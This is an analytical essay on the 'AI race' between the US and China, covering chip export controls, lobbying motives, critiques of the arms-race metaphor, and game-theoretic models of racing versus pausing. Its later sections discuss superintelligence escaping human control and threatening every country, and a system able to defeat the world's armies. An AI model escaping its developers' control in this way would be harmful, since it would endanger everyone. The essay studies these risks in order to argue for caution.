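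Trump's remark also shows how flexible the argument is. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Sacks said it proved that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's AI rules. By 2026 Trump was saying that America was far ahead, and he treated this too as a reason not to regulate. Someone could consistently believe both, because a lead is worth having whether it is large or small, but they should be able to say how large a lead would leave time for a 90-day review. Aschenbrenner did put a number on the lead he thought would leave room for caution.

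### Opposite policies from the same race

Companies on both sides of the dispute over chip exports appeal to the race. Anthropic wants tighter controls on the advanced chips that China can buy, and Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, the leading designer of those chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks sides with Nvidia, arguing that it is better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own.

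Each position suits the company that holds it. Nvidia would sell more chips under looser rules. Anthropic buys computing power and doesn't sell chips, so export controls cost it little and hold back its Chinese competitors.

US policy has also favored each side at different times. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022, and Rendall and colleagues note that the government has since loosened them repeatedly. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the Trump administration's new priority as exporting American chips, data storage and AI models around the world. It attributes the change partly to technology companies that had reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls.

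People have used the race argument on both sides of other disputes too. In the antitrust debate, the Biden administration answered the lobbyists in a 2021 executive order, which said the response to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". On safety rules, *Regulate or Compete?* accepts the aim of staying ahead of China and concludes that the American lead is large enough to allow guardrails, even if they stifle some innovation.

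| Policy | Who has used the race to support it | Who has used the race to oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip export controls | Anthropic, the Biden administration | Nvidia, David Sacks |
| Stronger antitrust enforcement | The Biden administration | Facebook, the technology lobby |
| Safety rules for AI companies | *Regulate or Compete?* | Andreessen Horowitz, Ted Cruz |

"We must beat China" can support both tighter and looser chip controls, so a lobbyist who says only that America is in a race has given no reason for either policy. The choice depends on other questions, such as what winning means. For Anthropic's Amodei it means reaching powerful AI first, and for Nvidia and Sacks it means that the world runs on American technology. Anthropic and Nvidia also disagree about whether a shortage of chips would slow China down or push it to develop better chips of its own.

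Still, once everyone accepts that the aim is to beat China, both sides have to argue in terms of American advantage. A proposal to write joint rules with China, or to accept a slower pace for everyone's safety, then looks like a concession before anyone has examined it. The race premise therefore strongly affects which policies are considered, but has much less effect on which of those is chosen. Self-interest has the most room to influence that second choice.

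The Internet Governance Project (2026) accuses Anthropic of contradicting itself. Limiting AI models worldwide would require China's cooperation, yet Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses it of stealing American companies' work. The charge is too strong, because a government can restrict a rival's weapons while negotiating with it, and Amodei's stated plan is to gain a lead and use the extra time to build AI carefully. China might well refuse to cooperate on those terms, but that would make the plan unlikely to succeed rather than contradictory.

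### From motive to truth

An opinion piece in Common Dreams calls the AI race story "a convenient lie for Big Tech and its political protectors". But a story can be convenient for the people who tell it and still be true, just as a locksmith can profit from warning about burglars who do exist. Self-interest is a good reason to check a claim, and to give the speaker's word less weight where nobody can check it, but it is not a reason to believe the opposite.

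Some people who believe in the race are plainly sincere, as Liu acknowledges. Officials in the Biden administration talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but Axios reporters found them "unusually blunt in private", according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They said, in effect, that nothing mattered except keeping China from getting there first. Officials speaking to reporters on background still have an audience, so this evidence is imperfect. But the officials also imposed chip controls that cost American companies sales, which is hard to explain as a favor to the industry as a whole.

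People with no obvious stake have made the argument too. In 2019 David Lee, who taught business at the University of Hong Kong, warned that antitrust action against Google, Facebook and Amazon could leave them less able to compete with Chinese companies (Biometric Update, *Antitrust action could doom U.S. in AI race, Hong Kong academic argues*). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests, as one of the assumptions running through the hearings. If senators and witnesses shared this belief, the companies didn't need to deceive anyone.

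Self-interest and sincere belief often lead to the same behavior. Aschenbrenner's investment fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. A critic can point to this as his motive for talking up the race, but someone who sincerely believed *Situational Awareness* would have bought the same shares.

The critique is more convincing when it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Companies and foundations can hire, fund and promote people who already believe in the race. Transformer gives examples from the Biden and Trump administrations. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded the think tanks CSET and RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies during the Biden years. Trump's main AI appointees came from a circle of investors and companies that includes Andreessen Horowitz,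 Scale AI and Peter Thiel. Even if all of these people were sincere, officials would still hear their view more often than its merits alone would explain. If so, the fact that nearly everyone in Washington accepts the race story is weak evidence that it is true.

The same caution applies to the critics. Liu's article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also supports the center where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu criticizes ideas that the foundation's grantees helped to spread, so the funding is not a simple explanation for the article. But a funder worried about catastrophic AI risk has an interest in weakening an argument against safety rules. Hashim, who co-wrote *When the chips are down* with three others, edits Transformer, so the article is not independent confirmation of the paper. Dismissing Abiri because he teaches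 at a Chinese university, as a China hawk might, would be no better than dismissing Nvidia's case because Nvidia sells chips.

### Evidence that could separate the two

The best test of sincerity is what people do when the argument goes against their own interests. If Nvidia asked for tighter controls on its own chips in order to beat China, few would doubt its sincerity. Internal documents would also be useful evidence, especially if they showed executives describing China differently to each other than to Congress.

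Changes of position are useful evidence when the timing is clear. The AI Now Institute recalls that in 2023 AI companies insisted they were firmly "pro-regulation". That year Altman told the Senate that government regulation would be critical. By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for a voluntary arrangement and relief from state laws. DeepSeek's success that January might have been an honest reason for the change, but not the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, saying it preferred federal rules.

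None of this would show whether the race argument is correct. That depends on its factual premises, some of which are easy to check. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, defended the size of American technology companies by saying that Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up". Beijing did not break them up, but it soon began enforcing antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent, and it passed new data protection laws. AI Now uses this record to rebut the claim that China leaves its technology companies alone, and the rebuttal holds whatever Sandberg's motives were.

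Abiri applies the same method to deregulation. He accepts the goal of beating China and asks whether the Regulation Sacrifice would help achieve it. It would help only if three claims were true, and he rejects all of them: that a lead gained through speed lasts, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that a country that races ahead without safeguards ends up more secure.

Against the first, Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A lead that disappears within months is worth less, but a rule that delays a model by a few months is also more likely to lose it. Abiri must therefore also claim that losing such a lead for a while would do little harm, and anyone who expects the first AGI to bring lasting dominance will reject that claim.

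His evidence on the second condition comes largely from environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. But carmakers and power companies were not competing for a prize that only the first to finish could win.

On the third, Abiri argues that deregulation would itself create security threats. Without checks on what models can do, more people could get help making biological weapons, and foreign governments could more easily use AI for disinformation. This is his best argument, because these dangers would remain even if the United States stayed ahead. It has less force against someone who wants companies to test their models but opposes a government requirement.

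Direct measurements of how much safety rules delay models and help Chinese companies would be more useful than any of these analogies. The June 2026 order and the state safety laws now make some of these measurements possible. Researchers could record how many weeks each review delayed a model, and whether Chinese companies gained customers or caught up in capability during those weeks. The results would count heavily against Sacks and Cruz if the delay was a week and China made no measurable gain, and heavily in their favor if it was six months and China then took the lead.

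## The view that the race metaphor is inaccurate and makes itself true

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race can do harm even when everyone who talks this way is sincere. Their paper, which shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics, treats such talk, an actual race and someone's victory as separate sources of risk.

Talk of an AI race can do harm even when there is no race. Politicians who think of AI as a contest have less patience for questions about what it is for, and by preparing to compete they may start the race they imagined. An actual race gives developers a reason to neglect safety and governance, and it could make conflict between countries more likely. Victory is dangerous even if nobody cut corners, because the winner might hold great power over everyone else.

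Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the talk of a race had some basis. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Their paper suggests that AI researchers describe the rush to powerful AI in ways that encourage collaboration. A researcher announcing a medical advance, for example, can present it as a gain for patients everywhere or as a defeat for a foreign laboratory. Researchers could reasonably be expected to help in 2018, but they had much less control over the rhetoric by 2025, when the president of the United States was describing AI as a race.

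### Where the comparison fails

Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that the arms-race framing is inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The journal's editors wrote in their introduction to her essay that AI is many technologies, and that probably most of their uses are not military. Unlike a missile, which has one purpose, a single advance in AI may help a hospital, a bank and an air force.

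In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) tested the military version of the claim against the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. Military budgets normally grow by 4% or 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 25%. In 2020 the United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research, or 0.7% of its defense budget. If that spending had doubled in a year and nothing else had changed, the whole budget would have grown by only 0.7%.

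This is a good answer to the claim that AI is driving up military budgets the way battleships did before the First World War. But it hardly applies to OpenAI or Google, because Wallace's definition covers only military spending, and private companies do most of the investing in AI. Scharre himself accepts that countries may be in a technology race to adopt AI across their economies.

Scharre also thinks military competition over AI is dangerous whatever people call it. If one army lets machines make faster decisions, its enemy may feel it has to do the same, until battles move too quickly for anyone to control. High-speed trading has caused similar trouble on stock markets, but there regulators can force everyone to accept automatic halts, and countries have no such regulator. Scharre compares this competition to what biologists call an arms race, in which predators and prey both evolve to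 be faster and neither gains, and by that definition there could be an AI arms race.

A more general objection is that competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. The Trump administration's AI plan compared the contest with China to the space race, which the United States won by landing people on the Moon. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing. One country develops a capability, the other develops it too, and both go on to the next. They argue that a country could turn a military lead into a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted for good, and that if this is what officials mean by winning, they should defend it in public.

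Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the first company to build a better model would dominate the market. Social networks are hard to leave because they become more useful as more people join. AI products have little of this advantage, and many users switch to whichever model is cheaper or more convenient. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether an AI company could keep its customers in some other way.

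It is not clear how to tell who is ahead. CEPA lists military systems, research spending, manufacturing and business adoption as possible measures, and warns that someone who picks among them selectively can support any conclusion. Its own review of them suggests that, on balance, the United States leads.

### Leaders who help their followers

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development differs from an ordinary race because a leader who speeds up often helps the others catch up, as knowledge spreads. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

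Their best example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Earlier language models began answering straight away, while a reasoning model like o1 first uses extra computation to work through the problem. Researchers had long suspected that this would help but did not know whether it would work on a large scale. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but by releasing o1 it showed every competitor that the approach worked, so they could put people and money into it with much less fear of wasting them. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

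According to Arbel and Tokson, o1 also changed what the companies were competing over. The American lead had depended largely on chips, data and money. The breakthrough showed that better algorithms could matter a great deal too, and Chinese labs were better placed to compete on those.

The example is convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size. Four months is a short time to build such a model from nothing, so DeepSeek may already have done much of the work. One release is also not enough to show that followers close the gap permanently, because the leader keeps developing new models while its rivals copy the last one.

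Knowledge also spreads in less open ways. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had distilled its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In the other direction, Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques. Spies could take much more by stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, considers such theft the most important threat to the American lead.

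Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies spread slowly. Countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the finest circuits on chips. These leads depend on factories, enormous investments and skills that are hard to write down. AI methods spread more easily, through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. But frontier AI needs chips made with lithography machines, so part of a lead in AI may last much longer than the algorithms stay secret. Amodei's case for export controls relies on this hardware lead.

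Google published the transformer when leading labs still shared much of their best work. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which would leave the public less able to debate the risks. Secrecy would also reduce some of the leaks that make leads short, so belief in the race could make the leaking-knowledge argument less true over time. But it would not stop rivals from learning that something is possible.

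The most serious exception is recursive self-improvement, Amodei's point that each generation of AI can help to build the next. Arbel and Tokson reply that a leader would gain a durable advantage only if this growth were exponential. A simple example shows why the kind of growth matters. Suppose a rival begins the process six months after the leader and then improves in the same way:

- If capability doubles every three months, the leader always stays four times as capable as its rival.
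- If capability rises by the same amount each month, the leader has gained twice as much as its rival after one year, but only 11% more after five.

Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns as progress runs into shortages of hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. Even if they are right, the early months could matter a great deal, because in Aschenbrenner's argument the lead has to last only long enough for the leader to disable its rival's weapons. Like Fearon, Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI could do this, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an attacker could reach. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal, which nobody can test in advance.

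### How a belief can make itself true

Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Werner describes a similar feedback loop between the United States and China. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Officials in one country come to believe that a rival is racing to dominate AI.
2. They spend heavily on AI and restrict the rival's access to chips.
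3. The rival's leaders cannot be sure why. They see the spending and the restrictions, hear talk of dominance, and conclude that the other country wants power over them.
4. They respond by spending more, restricting their own exports or, at worst, planning to stop the other side by force.
5. Officials in the first country take this response as proof that they were right, and do more of the same.

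The belief in a race may start out false and become true as people act on it. Companies may aim their warnings at US officials, but as Werner points out, China's leaders can hear them too. If those leaders accept that whoever comes second will be subjugated, they have good reason to catch up or, as Ferguson also fears, to move against Taiwan.

Werner gives some evidence that the loop had begun. After the United States restricted chip exports, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking. In May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. But this was China's third round of such investment in a decade, so the effort began before race talk spread in 2017. China also had reason to respond to the chip controls whatever Americans called them. These events are better evidence that rivalry escalates than that the word "race" makes it escalate.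 Experiments and historical comparisons are better ways to test the word's effect.

Organizations can also hurry without a foreign rival. The historian Lawrence Freedman argues in the anthology by Harding and colleagues that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real geopolitical need does. One of Scharre's own examples is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager blamed the pressure to meet a funding deadline, which less talk of foreign competitors would not have changed.

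Whether a belief can start a race also depends on the incentives. Suppose two governments each value the possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Value in a stag hunt | Value in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, a government does better to hold back as long as it thinks its rival is less than one-third likely to race. If alarming speeches raise both governments' estimates from 20% to 40%, both will race, although both would have preferred to hold back together. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speeches change nothing, because both governments would race anyway.

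The self-fulfilling argument therefore works only if the real situation is at least somewhat like a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports that view. It rejects the assumption that a rival is certain to race and argues that deterrence and cooperation can influence the rival's choice. People who expect the first superintelligence to bring permanent dominance may think the best outcome is to race while the rival does not, so calming the rhetoric would achieve much less with them.

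The race metaphor can be both inaccurate and self-fulfilling because believing it can make only some parts of it true. The belief can make two countries hurry and distrust each other, but it can't create a finish line. They could end up with all the harms of a race and nothing to win. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind the anthology, makes a similar point in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She writes that since nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule is "don't slow down ...".

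### What the metaphor leaves out

Harding, who ran global policy at Google DeepMind from 2016 to 2020, thinks competition between countries over AI is inevitable, but she objects to treating it as an arms race. In an interview with Khalili (2026), *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, she calls competition "normal and healthy" and says it can go together with cooperation.

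Harding prefers the comparison with the space race, because diplomacy brought that rivalry under a set of rules. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the Moon landing. The treaty supports her view that rivals can cooperate. It also counts against Arbel and Tokson's claim that cooperation is inconceivable when the only question is who finishes first, since the superpowers agreed on rules while they were still racing toward a clear goal.

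The story of two racing superpowers also leaves out most of the world. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that people mistake a contest among companies for one among countries. The leading AI companies compete for market share, so one company's gain is largely another's loss, but countries can all benefit from a useful technology. According to the essay, the metaphor harms middle powers such as Britain or Japan by making AI policy look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. These countries would do better to work out which foreign suppliers they depend on and what their own strengths are. Vietnam, for example, supports a domestic technology company and local language models while also working with foreign partners.

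Harding wants middle powers to form a coalition and suggests Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK as members. India would bring scale, Britain talent and Canada critical minerals. Together they would have more bargaining power, although they might still need American or Chinese models. Kono Taro, the former Japanese foreign minister, warns in the same collection that middle powers lose influence when they become complacent about new technology, a risk they would still face if they rejected the race metaphor.

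In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) thinks Western governments are also overlooking cooperation that already exists. He and his colleagues studied 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, covering a decade. The bodies had similar priorities, including accountability, data protection and help for workers, and differed mainly in their methods. They did not split into camps, as the usual story of US–China rivalry suggested they would. ASEAN, a group of Southeast Asian countries, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. APEC, whose members include both the United States and China, emphasizes keeping human officials in charge of those decisions. This is good evidence that governments can agree on what to worry about, but it doesn't show that their agreement leads any frontier firm to test its models more carefully.

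Counting the most powerful models also draws attention away from diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that a model close to the best is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. Both titles keep the word "race" but apply it to the use of AI, which suggests that the metaphor is hard to give up even for people who want to shift attention away from the most powerful models.

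Several contributors to the anthology would rather ask what AI is for. The entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox points to aviation, where companies compete but share strict safety standards, and flying has become the safest way to travel. Roy Austin, who directs an AI program at Howard University's law school, warns that a race to the bottom would erode civil rights. He wants excluded communities to help design AI systems.

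Other critics find racial assumptions in American talk of a race with China. In *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth predicted a new kind of geopolitics in which machine learning would force governments to compete and protect their own industries. The critics argue that when journalists and politicians describe this competition as a struggle between East and West, they turn a dispute between governments into a clash of civilizations, which makes compromise seem impossible. This language reminds them of the 1980s, when many Americans feared Japanese industry, and of older stereotypes of Asian people as devious.

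Such fears have harmed people who had nothing to do with foreign governments. The critics cite the 1982 killing of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, amid anger about Japanese cars. They also cite the China Initiative, which they associate with racial profiling. This Justice Department program looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions from 2018 to 2022. The criticism applies less to Amodei, who distinguishes the Chinese Communist Party from the people it governs, than to speakers who warn simply that "the Chinese" will win.

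### A lead can matter without a finish line

The contest can be real even if "race" is a poor metaphor for it. The Industrial Revolution had no finish line, but countries that industrialized late suffered for it. According to Scharre's own figures, China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output in 1790, and India and Europe had about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

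This history also weakens the argument from leaking knowledge. Other countries could learn about steam engines and factories, but most could not quickly build the industries to use them. Leaks help only those with the money, skills and equipment to use what they learn. China has far more of all three today than it had in 1800, so it could probably copy an American advance quickly, but a poorer country might not be able to.

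The comparison gives little support to deregulation, though. Industrial leads took decades to develop and depended on using technology throughout an economy as well as inventing it. A few months of safety testing would hardly have changed the result. Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead in AI is worth having and would protect it with investment in chips, data centers and electricity. They want governments to weigh the benefits of that lead against the drawbacks of weaker rules, as governments already do for medicines and cars.

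This reply is much weaker if a short lead could decide everything. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for other countries. Arbel and Tokson concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. They answer that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what people want, so the country that builds it first may be destroyed along with everyone else. That risk would be a reason not to race even if a short lead were decisive.

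## The view that racing is against the racers' own interest

If superintelligence could destroy the country that builds it, building it first may not be worth much. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how advanced AI might affect the world, therefore thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for the situation. In a May 2023 essay for Time, she argues that one side can at least get ahead and win in a classic arms race, but with AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Rushing could then be a mistake even for someone who cares only about their own survival.

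### People racing and reasons to race

An obvious objection is that the companies say they are racing and behave as if they were. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies that many people can build AI very fast without that being their best selfish move. Grace compares them to chess champions who play chess as hard as they can when all the prizes on offer are for checkers. The champions are not in a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and their strategy is a mistake.

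Grace cares about the distinction because people use the race to justify moving fast despite great harm to everyone else. They also use it to justify giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, assuming those rivals are too committed to winning. Both justifications hold only if the incentives really do reward racing. If rivals are racing by mistake, someone might still persuade them to slow down.

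The title of her 2026 essay comes from an image meant to distinguish how racers behave from what they have an incentive to do. Several cities are each trying to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do. Each horse might hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so the fact that other cities are bringing theirs in gives a city little reason to want the biggest horse in its own square.

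The Trojan horse analogy fails in one respect. The soldiers in the horse threaten mainly the city that lets them in, but a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten every country, including those that had refused to build one. A cautious country therefore can't protect itself just by not building one. If it will face much of the danger anyway, it may prefer to build one for a chance at the benefits.

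### When racing pays

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the case against racing depends on the size of the danger. Two players each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. If both race, they split the win evenly, and if both hold back, each gets 60. A catastrophe subtracts 1,000 from each player's payoff. Its probability is *q* if one player races and 2*q* if both do.

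A player that races alone gets 100 if nothing goes wrong and −1,000 if something does, so it expects 100 − 1,100*q*. A player that holds back while the other races wins nothing and still faces the danger, so it expects −1,000*q*. If both race, each expects 50 − 2,100*q*.

| What happens | *q* = 2% | *q* = 4% | *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 78 | 56 | −10 |
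| It holds back alone | −20 | −40 | −100 |
| Both race | 8 | −34 | −160 |

At 2%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the players end up with 8 each when they could have had 60. At 4%, it is a stag hunt. At 10%, neither player has any reason to race, even if the other does.

If the rival is restrained, racing becomes worse than restraint once *q* exceeds about 3.6%, where 100 − 1,100*q* falls below 60. If the rival also races, racing becomes worse once *q* exceeds about 4.5%, where 50 − 2,100*q* falls below −1,000*q*.

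The columns differ only in *q*. Two people could agree about the prize, the rival and how bad a catastrophe would be, and still disagree about which game this is because one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 4%. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did, therefore implies a claim about the level of risk.

Grace made a version of this argument in December 2022, in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a rule for how much risk of catastrophe turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, assuming that holding back leaves everyone as they were. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post replies to an advocate of racing who wrote that restraint makes sense only if the risk is "well north of 50%". By the post's rule, even a 50% threshold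 is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

The same rule would put the first threshold in the illustration at about 9%. The illustration's threshold is lower, at 3.6%, because mutual restraint there is worth 60 to each player instead of nothing. People who expect a good future from slower AI development have more to lose by racing, so they should accept less risk than people who think a pause would only preserve the present.

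### Whether one more racer adds danger

The illustration assumes that a second racer doubles the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is instead the same with one racer as with two, each player expects 50 − 1,050*q* when both race, which is always better than the −1,000*q* it expects from holding back alone. Mutual restraint is still stable when the risk is above 3.6%, but a player that is sure its rival will race has no reason to hold back, however high the risk.

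Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a more elaborate model on similar reasoning. Two players already in a race choose when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. Each player would suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival caused it, so the catastrophe cancels out when the player compares deploying with waiting. A worse catastrophe therefore does not slow them down. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy, even though they expect the result to be bad for them, the "suicide region". This region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

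This seems to contradict the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues, which, as Tan summarizes it, found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. RAND's players decide before a race starts, when each can still influence the other, while Tan's players assume the rival will accelerate whatever they do. The danger of misalignment can therefore be a good reason not to start a race without giving players already in one a reason to leave. Tan doesn't conclude that countries should race, and proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause or having the winner share the prize.

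Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether rushing makes a catastrophe more likely when someone else is already rushing. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) studies whether to let AI systems design their own successors, and also finds that the answer depends on the size of the risk and on whether the two parties' risks add together.

There are good reasons to think the risks from rival projects add up, at least partly. Two rushed projects have two chances to go wrong, and each makes the other hurry more. But if the first superintelligence can prevent all others, only the winner's precautions matter, and a careful developer would make the world safer by racing and beating a reckless one. Grace's essay in Time compares this reasoning to that of a person in a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. He knows that sprinting might break the ice for everyone,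 but decides to sprint anyway because he would do it more carefully than Bob.

Slowing down can also help even if the rival never does. In one example in the AI Impacts essay, the rival puts all its effort into speed and none into safety. AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A racer that works only on safety reduces its chance of winning from 50% to zero. This is still the best strategy in the model, because the rival gets half the benefit of the safety work, and losing to a rival with partly safe AI is better than winning with AI that has had no safety work.

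Grace says these models probably aren't very good and that small changes to them can reverse the advice drawn from them. This model's weak point is its assumption that a rival with no interest in safety would use someone else's safety research. But Rendall and colleagues see some hope in the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, since neither country wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. Governments could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason, without waiting for a treaty.

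### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. In their model, racing makes a state faster, but the state accepts a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. A state that pauses accepts no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes all, a safe loss is worth 0. If the winner loses control, both states lose an amount *C*, which can be much larger than 1.

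Suppose the two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to about 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. The formulas then give three ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, so either a mutual pause or a mutual race can last.
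- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Making the prize less one-sided helps. If the loser shares some of the benefits, so that a safe loss is worth 0.3, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing. The leader can then pause and still be more likely to win, even if the laggard races. The laggard has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but racing raises that to 38%, so it keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". It is a problem for the strategy of gaining a lead in order to slow down, because the lead that lets one state pause also gives the other more reason to race.

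The model is a good answer to the claim that a moratorium could never be in a state's interest. But its thresholds are low partly because it assumes that if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence without any risk, and neither loses any chance of winning. This is closer to a careful race than to a ban. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for decades and still leave some danger at the end, so states would need to fear a catastrophe more before agreeing to one.

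Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are taking the danger more seriously. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that November. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked. These are better evidence of what researchers and the public fear than of how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing the race. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium.

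### Arguing from the racers' own premises

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main premises of people like Aschenbrenner and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do. A state that raced under those conditions would face three dangers in turn.

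The first risk is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent for good might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. It might not know about the project, but something so large would be hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, but then the race is close and nobody has time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because if spies can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

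The second danger is losing control. Superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, and that speed would also make it hardest for its own developers to control. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be among the most dangerous to lose control of.

The third risk is tyranny at home, because whoever controlled such a system could overpower the rest of their own country as well as foreign enemies. A US project meant to protect democracy from China might therefore end American democracy.

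Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. On those numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race. The threshold is so high because they assume winning alone is worth only a fifth as much as cooperating.

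This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who holds both premises. It is much weaker against someone who wants America to stay ahead in technology generally, a view Katzke and Futerman describe as dominant in American politics at the time. They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad will build superintelligence.

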